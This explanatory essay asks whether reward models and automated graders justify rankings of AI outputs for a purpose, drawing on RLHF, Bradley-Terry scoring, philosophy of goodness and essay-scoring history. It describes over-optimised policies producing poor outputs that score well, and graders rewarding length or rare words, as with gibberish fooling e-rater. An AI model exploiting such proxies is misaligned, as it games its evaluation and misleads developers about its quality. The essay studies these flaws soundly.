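# Can reward models and graders justify ranking AI outputs for a purpose?

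## What are reward models and graders, and what do their scores mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to an AI system's output, usually a piece of text, to represent its quality. Reward models are one kind of grader, a term that covers every automatic evaluator of what AI systems write or do. Other graders include language models that give verdicts in words, checklists that a language model applies point by point, and ordinary programs that test whether an answer is right. Developers rely on graders because human evaluation is slow and expensive. They use the scores to choose which of several answers to show a user and which behaviour to reinforce in training. Whether a score also gives anyone a good reason to believe that one output serves its purpose better than another depends first on what the number is and where it comes from.

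### Training with feedback

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline under a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Part of that difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback.

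The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better. The team used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict which output a contractor would prefer.

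In the last step, the reward model replaced the contractors. For each prompt, the language model being trained, called the policy, wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy drifted from its starting point, because optimising a policy hard enough for a score tends to produce poor outputs that score well. This failure is called over-optimisation.

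The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The reward model had evidently picked up something they cared about, though the result doesn't show what. The rater no longer has to be a person. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a standard recipe in which the preference labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

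### Four kinds of grader

InstructGPT's grader was a scalar reward model, which returns a single number without an explanation. To make one, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one value. The model takes in the prompt and the whole answer, and the value it outputs at the end of the text is the score.

A language-model judge can still write text. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must ignore the answers' length, their order and the names of the assistants. It has to write a short explanation and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026)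 points out that this kind of verdict is awkward to use as a reward in training because it compares two answers without scoring either. Developers can also prompt a judge to grade one answer at a time.

A rubric grader scores an answer against a list of criteria, often written by another language model. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the list for the given instruction, and a second model marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted average of the marks. Suppose a rubric for a question about painkillers gives weight 5 to stating the maximum dose, 3 to saying when to see a doctor and 2 to using plain language. An answer that states the maximum dose in plain language but does not say when to see a doctor scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

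The last kind, the test program, involves little or no learned judgment. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, it compares the final answer with that solution. Lambert gives a simpler example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence but can't judge the poem itself.

These kinds mix in practice. The rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) contain both criteria that a program can verify from a value in the answer and "fuzzy" ones that require a model to estimate how much credit the answer deserves. A language-model judge may also produce the labels used to train a scalar reward model.

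Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have used evaluation metrics to score generated text automatically since the early 2000s. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that metrics and reward models do the same task, since both take generated content and return a measure of how good it is. Developers use metrics to find where a model falls short, whereas they use reward models to train it. Gehrmann also finds that the two research communities rarely cite each other, with citations between the fields making up less than 10% of the total.

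To show that the split causes problems, he ran an old metric, CometKiwi, on the hard cases in a reward-model benchmark made up of pairs of translations with human ratings for each. CometKiwi was three years old and had 550 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the higher-rated one 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On translations into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, scoring 59% against 71% from German and 59% against 77% from Chinese. These mixed results support the claim that metrics and reward models do the same job better than they support any claim about which does it best.

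A typical metric covers one narrow quality, such as whether a summary sticks to its source, and its developers can define that quality and let others check the scores against the definition. A general reward model, by contrast, has to score poems, code, medical advice and refusals on a single scale. Gehrmann adds that this scale often reflects the policies of the organisation that built it, so two such models are not really comparable.

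### Picking and training

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n outputs for one prompt, the grader scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, with extra computation for each query. Developers also use the scores to train the policy, either in the loop that Ouyang and colleagues ran or in a simpler method called rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring output for each prompt (often out of 10 to 30, sometimes more).

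Best-of-n selection uses only the order of a grader's scores, so the same output wins whether three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, since an output that scores far above the policy's average is reinforced more strongly than one that scores slightly above it. A grader that ranks outputs correctly but spaces their scores arbitrarily could therefore work well enough for best-of-n selection but distort reinforcement learning.

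### The Bradley-Terry model

Where do the distances come from? For most scalar reward models the answer is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength, and set the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the number e raised to the power of a score, the same rule reads:

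P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. To train a reward model, developers need a measure of how badly its scores fit the raters' choices, and they use the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores give to the choice the rater made:

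loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If answers A and B to the same prompt score 2.1 and 0.9, the formula turns the difference of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77 that a rater prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.23, or 1.46, if the rater chose B. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the scores gave the rejected answer, which is 0.23 if the rater chose A and 0.77 if the rater chose B. Over thousands of pairs these adjustments balance out, and the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as the model allows.

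*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions the formula makes about raters. The formula does not allow for ties. It assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but real people sometimes prefer C to A, and no three scores can represent that set of preferences. It also reduces every quality of an answer to one number, so a safe but unhelpful answer and a helpful but risky one must be scored on the same scale.

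### What a score can and cannot mean

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives A 102.1 and B 100.9. The difference is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change, and the data fit both sets of scores equally well. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains, they usually solve it by imposing a constraint that determines the scores. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar when they shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A negative score from that model means that an answer scored below the average sample answer, not that it is bad.

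The same freedom exists separately for each prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. They never compare a goldfish poem with a tax calculation, so adding 5 to every score for the poem prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for the tax prompt would not change the loss.

This affects how outputs are chosen for further training. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four outputs each, and shows two ways to choose five outputs. One takes the best output for each prompt. The other takes the five highest scores overall, which selects two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score is only 0.6. But if those are Bradley-Terry scores, adding 0.5 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores would fit the raters' comparisons equally well, and that prompt would then get at least three of the five places. In a real reward model, such constants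 aren't random, because one network computes all the scores. The differences between prompts may well be meaningful, but no comparison in the training data tested them.

A single score is not a probability, because the formula only yields a probability when there is a second answer to the same prompt. Lambert's book at one point describes reward models as giving the probability that a text is "of high quality", but this is imprecise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that anyone who needs real confidence values from such a model, for instance to decide when to block an answer, has to add a separate calibration step. Some scalar graders are built to estimate an absolute quantity. For example, outcome reward models learn from answers individually labeled right or wrong, and they estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

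The difference between two scores reflects how often raters would choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. Ouyang and colleagues define it as the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other, so a gap of 1.2 means odds of about 3.3 to 1. If nearly every rater spots a clumsy first sentence but half miss a wrong dose, the clumsy sentence produces a larger gap than the wrong dose. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert reports that they commonly keep only which answer the rater chose for training. Meta included preference strength in the training loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

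A preference label does not record why the rater chose an answer. Suppose a rater picks A because B gets a date wrong, and A is also longer and more polite. The label records only that A was preferred. A reward model can lower its loss on this pair by learning to spot wrong dates, but also by learning to count words or detect politeness. This is how reward models can come to favour features that have little to do with quality. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives the rater saw, and all of them may have been wrong.

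The formula takes only a prompt and an output, so it has no separate input for the output's purpose. The purpose can be stated in the prompt, in the instructions that developers give to raters or to a language-model judge, or in a rubric. If none of these states it, the raters have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and they conceded that the guess might differ from what the user had in mind. At first they also asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but they stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Toxic text that does damage in a public chatbot, for example, might be what someone needs to train a toxicity detector.

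The InstructGPT team also changed its labeling priorities. For the training data, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". When a user asks for something harmful, the two instructions can lead to opposite rankings of the same pair of answers, and the reward model used to train InstructGPT learned from labels made under the first instruction.

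## What would make a ranking justified for a purpose?

In 2009 the psychologist Shigeru Watanabe published an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell good paintings by children from bad ones. The birds learned from human labels, much as a reward model does, and then sorted paintings they had never seen. Few people would conclude that the pigeons could judge art. Working out what they lacked helps show what a reward model or a language-model judge would need before anyone had reason to accept its rankings.

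### Pigeons as art critics

Watanabe used paintings from an elementary school in Tokyo. Fritz-Laylin and Carpenter report in *Could a pigeon be the next great art critic?* that the school's art teacher graded 57 paintings, and ten adults then classified those with high and low grades as good or bad. According to Scientific American's *What Is Beauty?*, Watanabe used a painting only if all ten adults agreed with the teacher. That left 15 good paintings and 15 bad ones, half of them watercolours and half pastels. He also controlled for brightness and size so the pigeons could not sort the paintings by either.

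Four pigeons saw ten good and ten bad paintings on a screen. If a bird pecked a key while a good painting was showing, it got four seconds at a feeder, and if it pecked during a bad one, it got nothing. The birds needed 22 sessions on average to learn the task, according to Scientific American's *The Pigeon as Art Critic*. Watanabe then showed them the ten remaining paintings. By Fritz-Laylin and Carpenter's account, they pecked 35% of the time when shown new good paintings and 15% of the time when shown new bad ones. Memory of the training pictures can't explain that gap, but the test was small, with four birds and ten new paintings, and the birds made many errors.

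Watanabe altered the paintings to find out what the pigeons were using to sort them. The pigeons still sorted them when he shrank them or covered the top, bottom, left or right, but did badly when he removed the colour. They coped with a slight mosaic effect but not a strong one. So they seem to have relied on colour and overall pattern rather than a detail in one corner.

A follow-up, *Discrimination of painting style and quality* (Watanabe, 2011), used scrambled images, which keep the small elements of a picture but destroy its layout. Pigeons that had learned to separate Japanese paintings from Impressionist ones could still do so after scrambling, but those that had learned to separate good children's paintings from bad ones mostly could not. The birds used local details to judge style and the whole composition to judge quality, which is a more defensible cue than a sceptic might have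 expected.

*Pigeons Trained to Find Good Art* (Gordon, 2009) quotes Watanabe as saying that the experiments demonstrated "the ability of discrimination" but not "the ability to enjoy painting". A justified ranking probably requires something other than enjoyment, though, because an examiner can mark an essay correctly without enjoying it.

A more serious gap is that the training would have worked just as well with labels unrelated to quality. Vokey and Tangen's *Learning an Artist's Style* describes an earlier study in which Watanabe and two colleagues trained pigeons to tell Picasso from Monet. Those birds later sorted other cubists from other impressionists, and nobody thinks they were ranking the painters. In both studies, the birds learned to pick out the class of pictures that was rewarded with food. If Watanabe had rewarded pecks at the bad paintings instead, the birds would presumably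 have learned to pick those out.

Training a scalar reward model has the same symmetry. If developers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in every preference pair, a model with the sign of every score reversed would fit the new labels exactly as well as the original model fitted the old ones. Sorting outputs to match the raters' sorting, using whatever features produce the match, is called discrimination. It can be accurate and useful, but it follows whatever order the labels contain.

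The greyscale result is also ambiguous. If colour is part of what makes a child's painting good, a human critic should have trouble with greyscale copies too. If colour only happened to correlate with quality in these 30 paintings, the pigeons were relying on something irrelevant. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the adults judged the paintings without a shared list of reasons. The University of Melbourne's *Pigeons know the difference between good and bad art* points out that people often agree that something is beautiful but find it hard to explain why.

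### Good of a kind and good for a purpose

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1956 that a thing can be good or bad only as a thing of some kind. In his example, someone who sees that a distant object is red, and hears from a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes that it is a car, can conclude that it is a red car. No one could learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car". "Big" works the same way as "good", since a big flea is not a big animal.

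Some of Geach's contemporaries argued that because the qualities that make a knife good are not those that make a stomach good, what all uses of "good" share must be approval, not description. Geach replied that we can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and once we know the number, its square is fixed. Likewise, once we know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, whether a particular one is good does not depend on anyone's taste.

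He added that some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard. "Output" and "response" are nearly as empty, so raters have to guess when nobody tells them what a response is for.

In the chapter "Instrumental and Technical Goodness" of *The Varieties of Goodness*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright describes a man carving meat who says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. The man relies on a causal link between sharpness and smooth slices, which may not hold for some materials. He also relies on a logical link between smooth slices and a better knife, which holds only because he wants smooth slices. Given that aim, his verdict is true or false, so he can be mistaken.

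The same goes for verdicts that mention a user. A knife with a small handle may really be better for someone with small hands. But a man who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather is not judging how well it cuts, so his preference can't be mistaken. Von Wright admits that an observer can't always tell the two cases apart, because a pleasant handle may improve the cut or may only feel nice. Preference labels record no reasons, so when a rater picks the politer of two answers, we can't tell from the label whether the politeness made the answer better for its purpose or the rater just liked it.

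### Two summaries of a drug trial

Suppose researchers gave 400 adults with migraine either a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and two summaries accurately report the result.

Summary A is three sentences long. It gives the drug's effect as 1.1 fewer migraine days a month than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.1. It also states that 6% of patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, compared with 2% on placebo. It ends with the caveats that the trial excluded people over 65 and that nobody knows what happens after 12 weeks.

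Summary B is a page long. It explains what a placebo is and how the researchers compared the groups. It states firmly that the drug works but that the benefit is modest, about one fewer migraine day a month. It mentions side effects without figures and leaves out the age limit.

Summary A is better for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a 70-year-old patient, because B doesn't mention that the trial had no patients of that age. B is better for someone who has seen the drug in the news and wants a plain overview, because understanding A requires knowing what a confidence interval is. These rankings don't contradict each other, because they are for different purposes. Each also implies a causal claim that could be false. One way to test the first would be to give each summary to a different group of doctors and compare what they prescribe.

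### Criteria, standards and synthesis

In *On grading* (1950), J. O. Urmson asked how people apply words such as "good" in ordinary work, and used the sorting of apples as his model. Brand Blanshard recounts and criticises the argument in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, a chapter of *Reason and Goodness*. Graders label an apple "super" if it has a certain size, ripeness and colour. Two graders who disagree can usually settle the matter by looking at the apple again, because they accept the same criteria and disagree only about whether the apple meets them.

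Disputes about the criteria themselves are harder to settle. Urmson conceded that there is no umpire when two moral codes set different standards, though he thought almost everyone would call a code more enlightened if it brought more health, wealth and happiness. He also held that applying a grade word is an act of choice, not a statement. Blanshard objected that acts are neither true nor false, so on this view evidence could not make a grade more or less probable. The objection is good, but a ranking for a stated purpose can largely avoid it, because whether A helps the doctor prescribe more safely is a factual question, whatever "good" means in ethics.

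Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped establish evaluation as a discipline, broke the reasoning into steps. The evaluator chooses criteria, sets standards for doing well on each, measures performance, and combines the results into a verdict. The argument therefore needs both factual premises about performance and value premises about what matters, and a complex case may need several hundred premises in all. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven treats the verdict as a conclusion that people can support or contest like any other.

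With invented marks and weights, the steps look like this for the two summaries:

| Criterion | Mark for A | Mark for B | Weight for the doctor | Weight for the general reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect and its uncertainty | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Side effects | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Who was left out of the trial | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear without medical training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | | A 1.00, B 0.35 | A 0.50, B 0.70 |

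The marks are the factual premises, and they are the same for both readers. Only the weights change, and the order reverses.

Stake, Migotsky and colleagues dispute this account of evaluation in *The evolving syntheses of program value*. They argue that valuing is already part of perception, and that this kind of valuing, repeatedly refined, is more basic than any list of criteria. They also doubt that rules for the final step reduce bias, because bias will get into the statements the rules take as input. The table supports this doubt. If the weight for clarity were 2 instead of 5, A would also win for the general reader, and nothing in the arithmetic shows which weight is right.

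King answers the first objection in *Criteria and standards* by saying that the reasoning exists even when nobody states it, and that conclusions are stronger when people can see the reasoning. An experienced doctor may still pick the better summary at a glance and be right nearly every time. Whether a justified ranking needs stated reasons is a separate dispute, but without them the case for trusting a ranking has to rest on how it behaves.

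### What raters' comparisons are evidence of

If goodness depends on a kind and a purpose, a preference label alone cannot settle which output is better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference by itself leaves out most of what those values mean. They want developers to align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those for a good assistant, rather than with the preferences of its users or makers.

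On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a rater who compares two answers judges "goodness-of-a-kind", such as which answer is better as an assistant's reply, rather than reporting what they want, all things considered. A rater who dislikes a politician can still mark an accurate summary of his speech as the better summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current training methods for conflating the two kinds of comparison. On this view, preference pairs are imperfect data about a standard, since raters may misunderstand the standard, apply it carelessly or let their own likes and dislikes influence them. When OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first for training and truthfulness first for evaluation, they were supplying data about two different standards, even if what they themselves wanted had not changed.

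Theorists of educational testing reached a similar view of scores. Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that validity depends on how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them, so a test is not valid in itself. Michael Kane later asked test users to set out that support as a chain of inferences. The chain runs from a performance to a score, from the score to how the person would do on similar tasks, from there to the wider ability, and from the ability to a decision, and a weak inference at any step undermines the decision.

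Suppose a reward model scores Summary A at 2.1 and Summary B at 0.9. A developer who uses those scores to choose summaries for the doctor has to assume that other summaries with the same content would score about the same, that high scores go with what a prescriber needs, and that picking by score gives her better summaries than she would otherwise get. Evidence that the model picks good overviews for the general public supports none of these assumptions, because the same model could be valid for one use and invalid for the other.

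Von Wright distinguishes criteria-tests from symptom-tests. A criteria-test measures what excellence consists in, as a stopwatch does for a solo runner. A symptom-test measures something that usually goes along with excellence, so it can mislead. For example, brilliant marks at medical school are a symptom of a good doctor, but they don't conclusively prove that someone is one. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem comes close to a criteria-test if the purpose is to get the right answer. A reward model's score is a symptom-test for nearly every purpose, and anyone who relies on it needs evidence that the score and the quality go together.

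### Five conditions

These arguments suggest five conditions that a grader's ranking should meet to count as justified for a purpose. None of the philosophers or testing theorists proposed the list in this form.

The most familiar condition is agreement with competent raters. When people share criteria, as Urmson's apple graders do, the best available evidence of the right order comes from those who know the purpose and can check the criteria. Competence depends on the purpose and even on the criterion. A general reader can tell whether Summary B is clear, but not whether it describes the trial accurately. A grader may also be right where the raters are wrong, though showing this would take other evidence. Agreement can't be enough on its own, since the pigeons also agreed with competent raters to some extent.

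Invariance means that the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged. Watanabe tested for it by shrinking paintings, since printing a painting smaller does not make it worse. For the doctor, writing "6 in 100" instead of "6%" should not change Summary A's rank.

A grader has construct sensitivity if its verdict changes when an edit changes the relevant quality. (Testing theorists call the quality that a score is meant to measure the "construct.") If someone drops the decimal point, so that Summary A promises 11 fewer migraine days instead of 1.1, the summary is badly wrong and its score should fall sharply. A grader needs both construct sensitivity and invariance, because either is easy to achieve alone. A grader that gave every summary the same score would be perfectly invariant, and one that lowered the score after any edit would catch every wrong number an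 edit introduced.

Which edits should change a score depends on the purpose and is not always obvious. A general reader may find "6 in 100" easier to understand than "6%", in which case it should score slightly higher. Similarly, we can't say whether the pigeons were right to respond differently to the greyscale paintings until we know what made the originals good.

Geach's and von Wright's arguments lead directly to purpose sensitivity, the condition that the ranking of the same outputs should change when the stated purpose calls for a different order and stay the same when it doesn't. If the weights in the table are right, a grader that puts A first for both readers is wrong about one of them, however often it agrees with doctors. But the order should stay the same when, for example, a pharmacist asks for the summary with the same patient in mind. The pigeons could not have met this condition,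 since they had no information in the experiment about what the paintings were for.

Last, the ranking must hold up in use. Von Wright remarks that anyone who calls a knife better has expectations about how it will cut, and will admit to a mistake if it doesn't meet them. Similarly, doctors who receive the winning summaries should make better decisions than doctors who receive the losing ones. This must remain true when developers pick the best of a hundred summaries or train a policy on the scores, which can produce summaries unlike any that the raters compared.

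Meeting all five conditions would give someone good reason to accept a ranking, but wouldn't prove that it is right. The conditions also take the purpose and its criteria as given, so a grader could meet all five while applying a standard that people ought to reject. Urmson's problem would then return, because there is no umpire to settle disputes over standards.

### When a purpose leaves the order open

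A purpose doesn't always settle which of two outputs is better, though the examples so far have assumed that it does. Suppose a hospital wants to print one summary in a newsletter that both doctors and patients read. By the table's figures, A leads by 0.65 on the doctor's weights and B leads by 0.20 on the general reader's. The newsletter's purpose doesn't determine how much each set of weights should count, and the ranking depends on that. A wins if the editors give the doctor's weights more than about 24% of the total, and B wins if they give them less.

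Some comparisons can still be justified. If Summary C is identical to A except that it leaves out the age limit, A is better on one criterion and equal on the others, so it ranks higher under any weights that count that criterion at all. The purpose then supports a partial order, in which A ranks above C but neither ranks above or below B. A scalar reward model can't express this because it gives every summary a number, which places B above, below or level with each of the others.

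Giving A and B equal scores would not solve the problem either. If they were equal, any small improvement to A, such as correcting a typing error, would put it ahead. But that correction would not settle the choice for an editor who can't choose between them because they serve different readers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several representations that can leave a pair unranked. One keeps a separate score for each value, another gives a range instead of a single number, and a third, called a CP-net, records preferences about one feature at a time with the rest held fixed.

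Single numbers also can't represent circles, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Raters' preferences contain such circles, and betterness may too. Von Wright points out that one chess player may usually beat a second, and the second usually beat a third, yet the first may still lose to the third. He calls the demand that every form of goodness be transitive, and so free of such circles, "a distorting rationalization".

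The usual reply is that people can often settle the trade-offs when the task is narrow enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this themselves. They say that learning a reward function is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale, which implies that it can be suitable within them. The doctor with a 70-year-old patient is in such a context. She can say that the age limit matters more to her than a friendly explanation of placebos, and would probably say the same tomorrow.

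Developers can therefore sometimes turn a partial order into a full one by stating the purpose more exactly, for instance by printing one summary for doctors and another for patients. Similarly, if a knife carves mutton well and pork badly, von Wright would call it a good mutton knife and a poor pork knife. But he warns against assuming that every kind of thing divides neatly into kinds with one purpose each. If the hospital has room for only one summary, describing the purpose more narrowly won't help, and the editors have to decide how much weight to give each group of readers.

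The gap matters more for training than for selection. Editors choosing a summary to print only need one that no other summary beats, so either A or B will do. Reinforcement learning also uses the difference between the scores, so a model trained on them would learn to write more like A or more like B by an amount that the purpose doesn't justify.

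## Does agreement with human raters show that a grader judges quality?

Agreement with competent raters is the easiest of the five conditions to check. Developers collect verdicts from people, run the grader on the same outputs and count the matches. Testing companies did this with computer-graded student essays decades before anyone trained a reward model, and their experience shows that a high match rate can hide serious flaws in a grader.

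### Trins and proxes

As an English teacher, Ellis Page had spent his weekends marking essays, and in 1964 he began a project at the University of Connecticut to have a computer do it. He called the qualities a reader cares about "trins", from "intrinsic", and the measurable stand-ins for them "proxes", from "approximation". For example, apt word choice is a trin. Computers at the time couldn't measure it, but they could calculate the share of a student's words that weren't on a list of common words, and Page used that share as a prox.

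Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a first trial in which at least four teachers rated each of 272 essays. The program took 30 measurements of every essay, and a standard statistical procedure weighted them so that their sum came as close as possible to the teachers' ratings. Longer words went with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), as did more commas (0.34) and more words overall (0.32). Apostrophes went with lower ratings (−0.23). The weighted sum of all 30 measurements had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' ratings.

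Page then fitted the weights to one set of essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the computer, under the title "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations all fall between 0.44 and 0.61, and a reader can't tell from the table which judge is the computer. Yet by Page's own account, the program largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words inside every sentence would have made the essays unreadable but left most of the 30 measurements unchanged.

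Page didn't claim that the program understood anything. He was content "to settle for the correlates of these true characteristics", because nobody knew precisely enough what raters were doing to program a computer to do it (quoted in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*).

He also had 32 English teachers rate essays on five traits. The same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) about as well as those for ideas (0.72). Counting commas is unlikely to measure creativity. The teachers' marks for creativity probably followed the same general impression as their other marks, and the proxes probably tracked that impression.

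### Why a program can agree better than a person

By 1995 the program had improved further. Viadero (1995), in *Magic Marker*, reports that Page's team tuned it on 1,014 essays from a licensing exam for teachers and tested it on another 300, each with six human ratings. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of the six ratings and predicted that average better than pools of two or three judges did. A psychologist who reanalysed the data took this as a sign that the computer was "getting at the essence of the essay".

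But a program can win this contest through consistency alone. Two judges' scores typically correlate at only 0.5 or 0.6. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and each judge's score is the sum of a part that all judges share and a random part of the judge's own. A seventh judge's scores would then correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the six, while a program that reproduced only the shared part would reach 0.93. The shared part could be a sound sense of argument, a preference for long essays, or some of each. Adding more judges averages out the random parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

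One student, Nicolas Wright, wrote a grammatical but absurd essay opposing an outdoor club for children because they might face tsunamis, rabid aardvarks or sharks in the pool. The program gave it a high score. The researchers replied that few students would risk failing an exam this way, and that the computer could flag crank essays for a person to read. People had much the same argument on a larger scale 20 years later.

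### The nonsense-essay generator

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had long directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish full of long, rare words. Its best-known target was e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) that worked alongside a human rater to score essays in the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate schools. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that e-rater estimated the quality of vocabulary from the length and rarity of words, and the quality of development and organisation from the number and length of paragraphs.

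Perelman submitted essays through a practice website that used e-rater. Of the 38 that received scores, 16 got a 6, the highest mark, and none got less than 4. One of the top essays included the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". *BABEL Generator* lists each essay's length beside its score. All four essays that scored 4 had fewer than 540 words, while 14 of the 16 that scored 6 had more than 950. The site did not score one other essay and displayed a warning that its 1,071 words were too many.

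ETS responded with its own experiment. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) produced more than 100,000 essays with the generator and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 without any warning. They then trained a detector to tell these essays from real ones with similar scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had given all but one of those 90 a 1 or declared them unscorable. Cahill and colleagues add that in important exams, an essay goes to further human raters if e-rater's score is far from the first rater's.

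The detector used the same measurements that e-rater used for scoring. The generator's words were so rare that its vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real students. E-rater's formula only added up weighted measurements, so it scored this abnormal vocabulary as very good.

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no student could run the generator in an exam room. He had built the generator to show that e-rater did not measure writing ability, and he argued that students could still raise their scores by padding their essays and memorising long words. He pointed out that the newer e-rater in the ETS study still gave high marks to gibberish, including a 5 to about three quarters of the essays for the teachers' exam.

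Cahill and colleagues address how much a real student could gain this way by citing an earlier ETS study. In that study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to detect than pure gibberish.

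Perelman makes the stronger case about what e-rater measured. The detector recognises gibberish from one generator, and adding it did not make the score depend on meaning. But the gibberish doesn't show that e-rater mis-scored honest essays, because students who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. In von Wright's terms, e-rater was a symptom-test, which could work as long as the symptom and the quality occurred together.

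How strongly length correlates with human scores depends on the exam. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman reports that length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He also quotes e-rater's developers, who admitted that a grader using only length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

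A single agreement figure can also hide where a grader goes wrong. On one of the two graduate-admission essays, e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might have taught these students to memorise long, well-written passages, which a human rater would mark down for being somewhat off topic. E-rater also scored African American test takers lower than human raters did. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a comparison in which e-rater gave organisation and development too much weight and sometimes gave content too little.

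### Auditing the labels

Today's graders are language models, which can represent far more of a text's meaning than Page's counts could. But developers still check them by their agreement with labels, and the labels themselves may be easy to predict from surface features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, an August 2026 preprint by Chen, Chen and colleagues, measured how easily labels can be predicted this way. Its audit of the labels doesn't involve a judge, though the preprint also reports an experiment in which language-model judges score edited sentences.

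Chen and colleagues define the validation power of a label set as follows:

validation power = human ceiling − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

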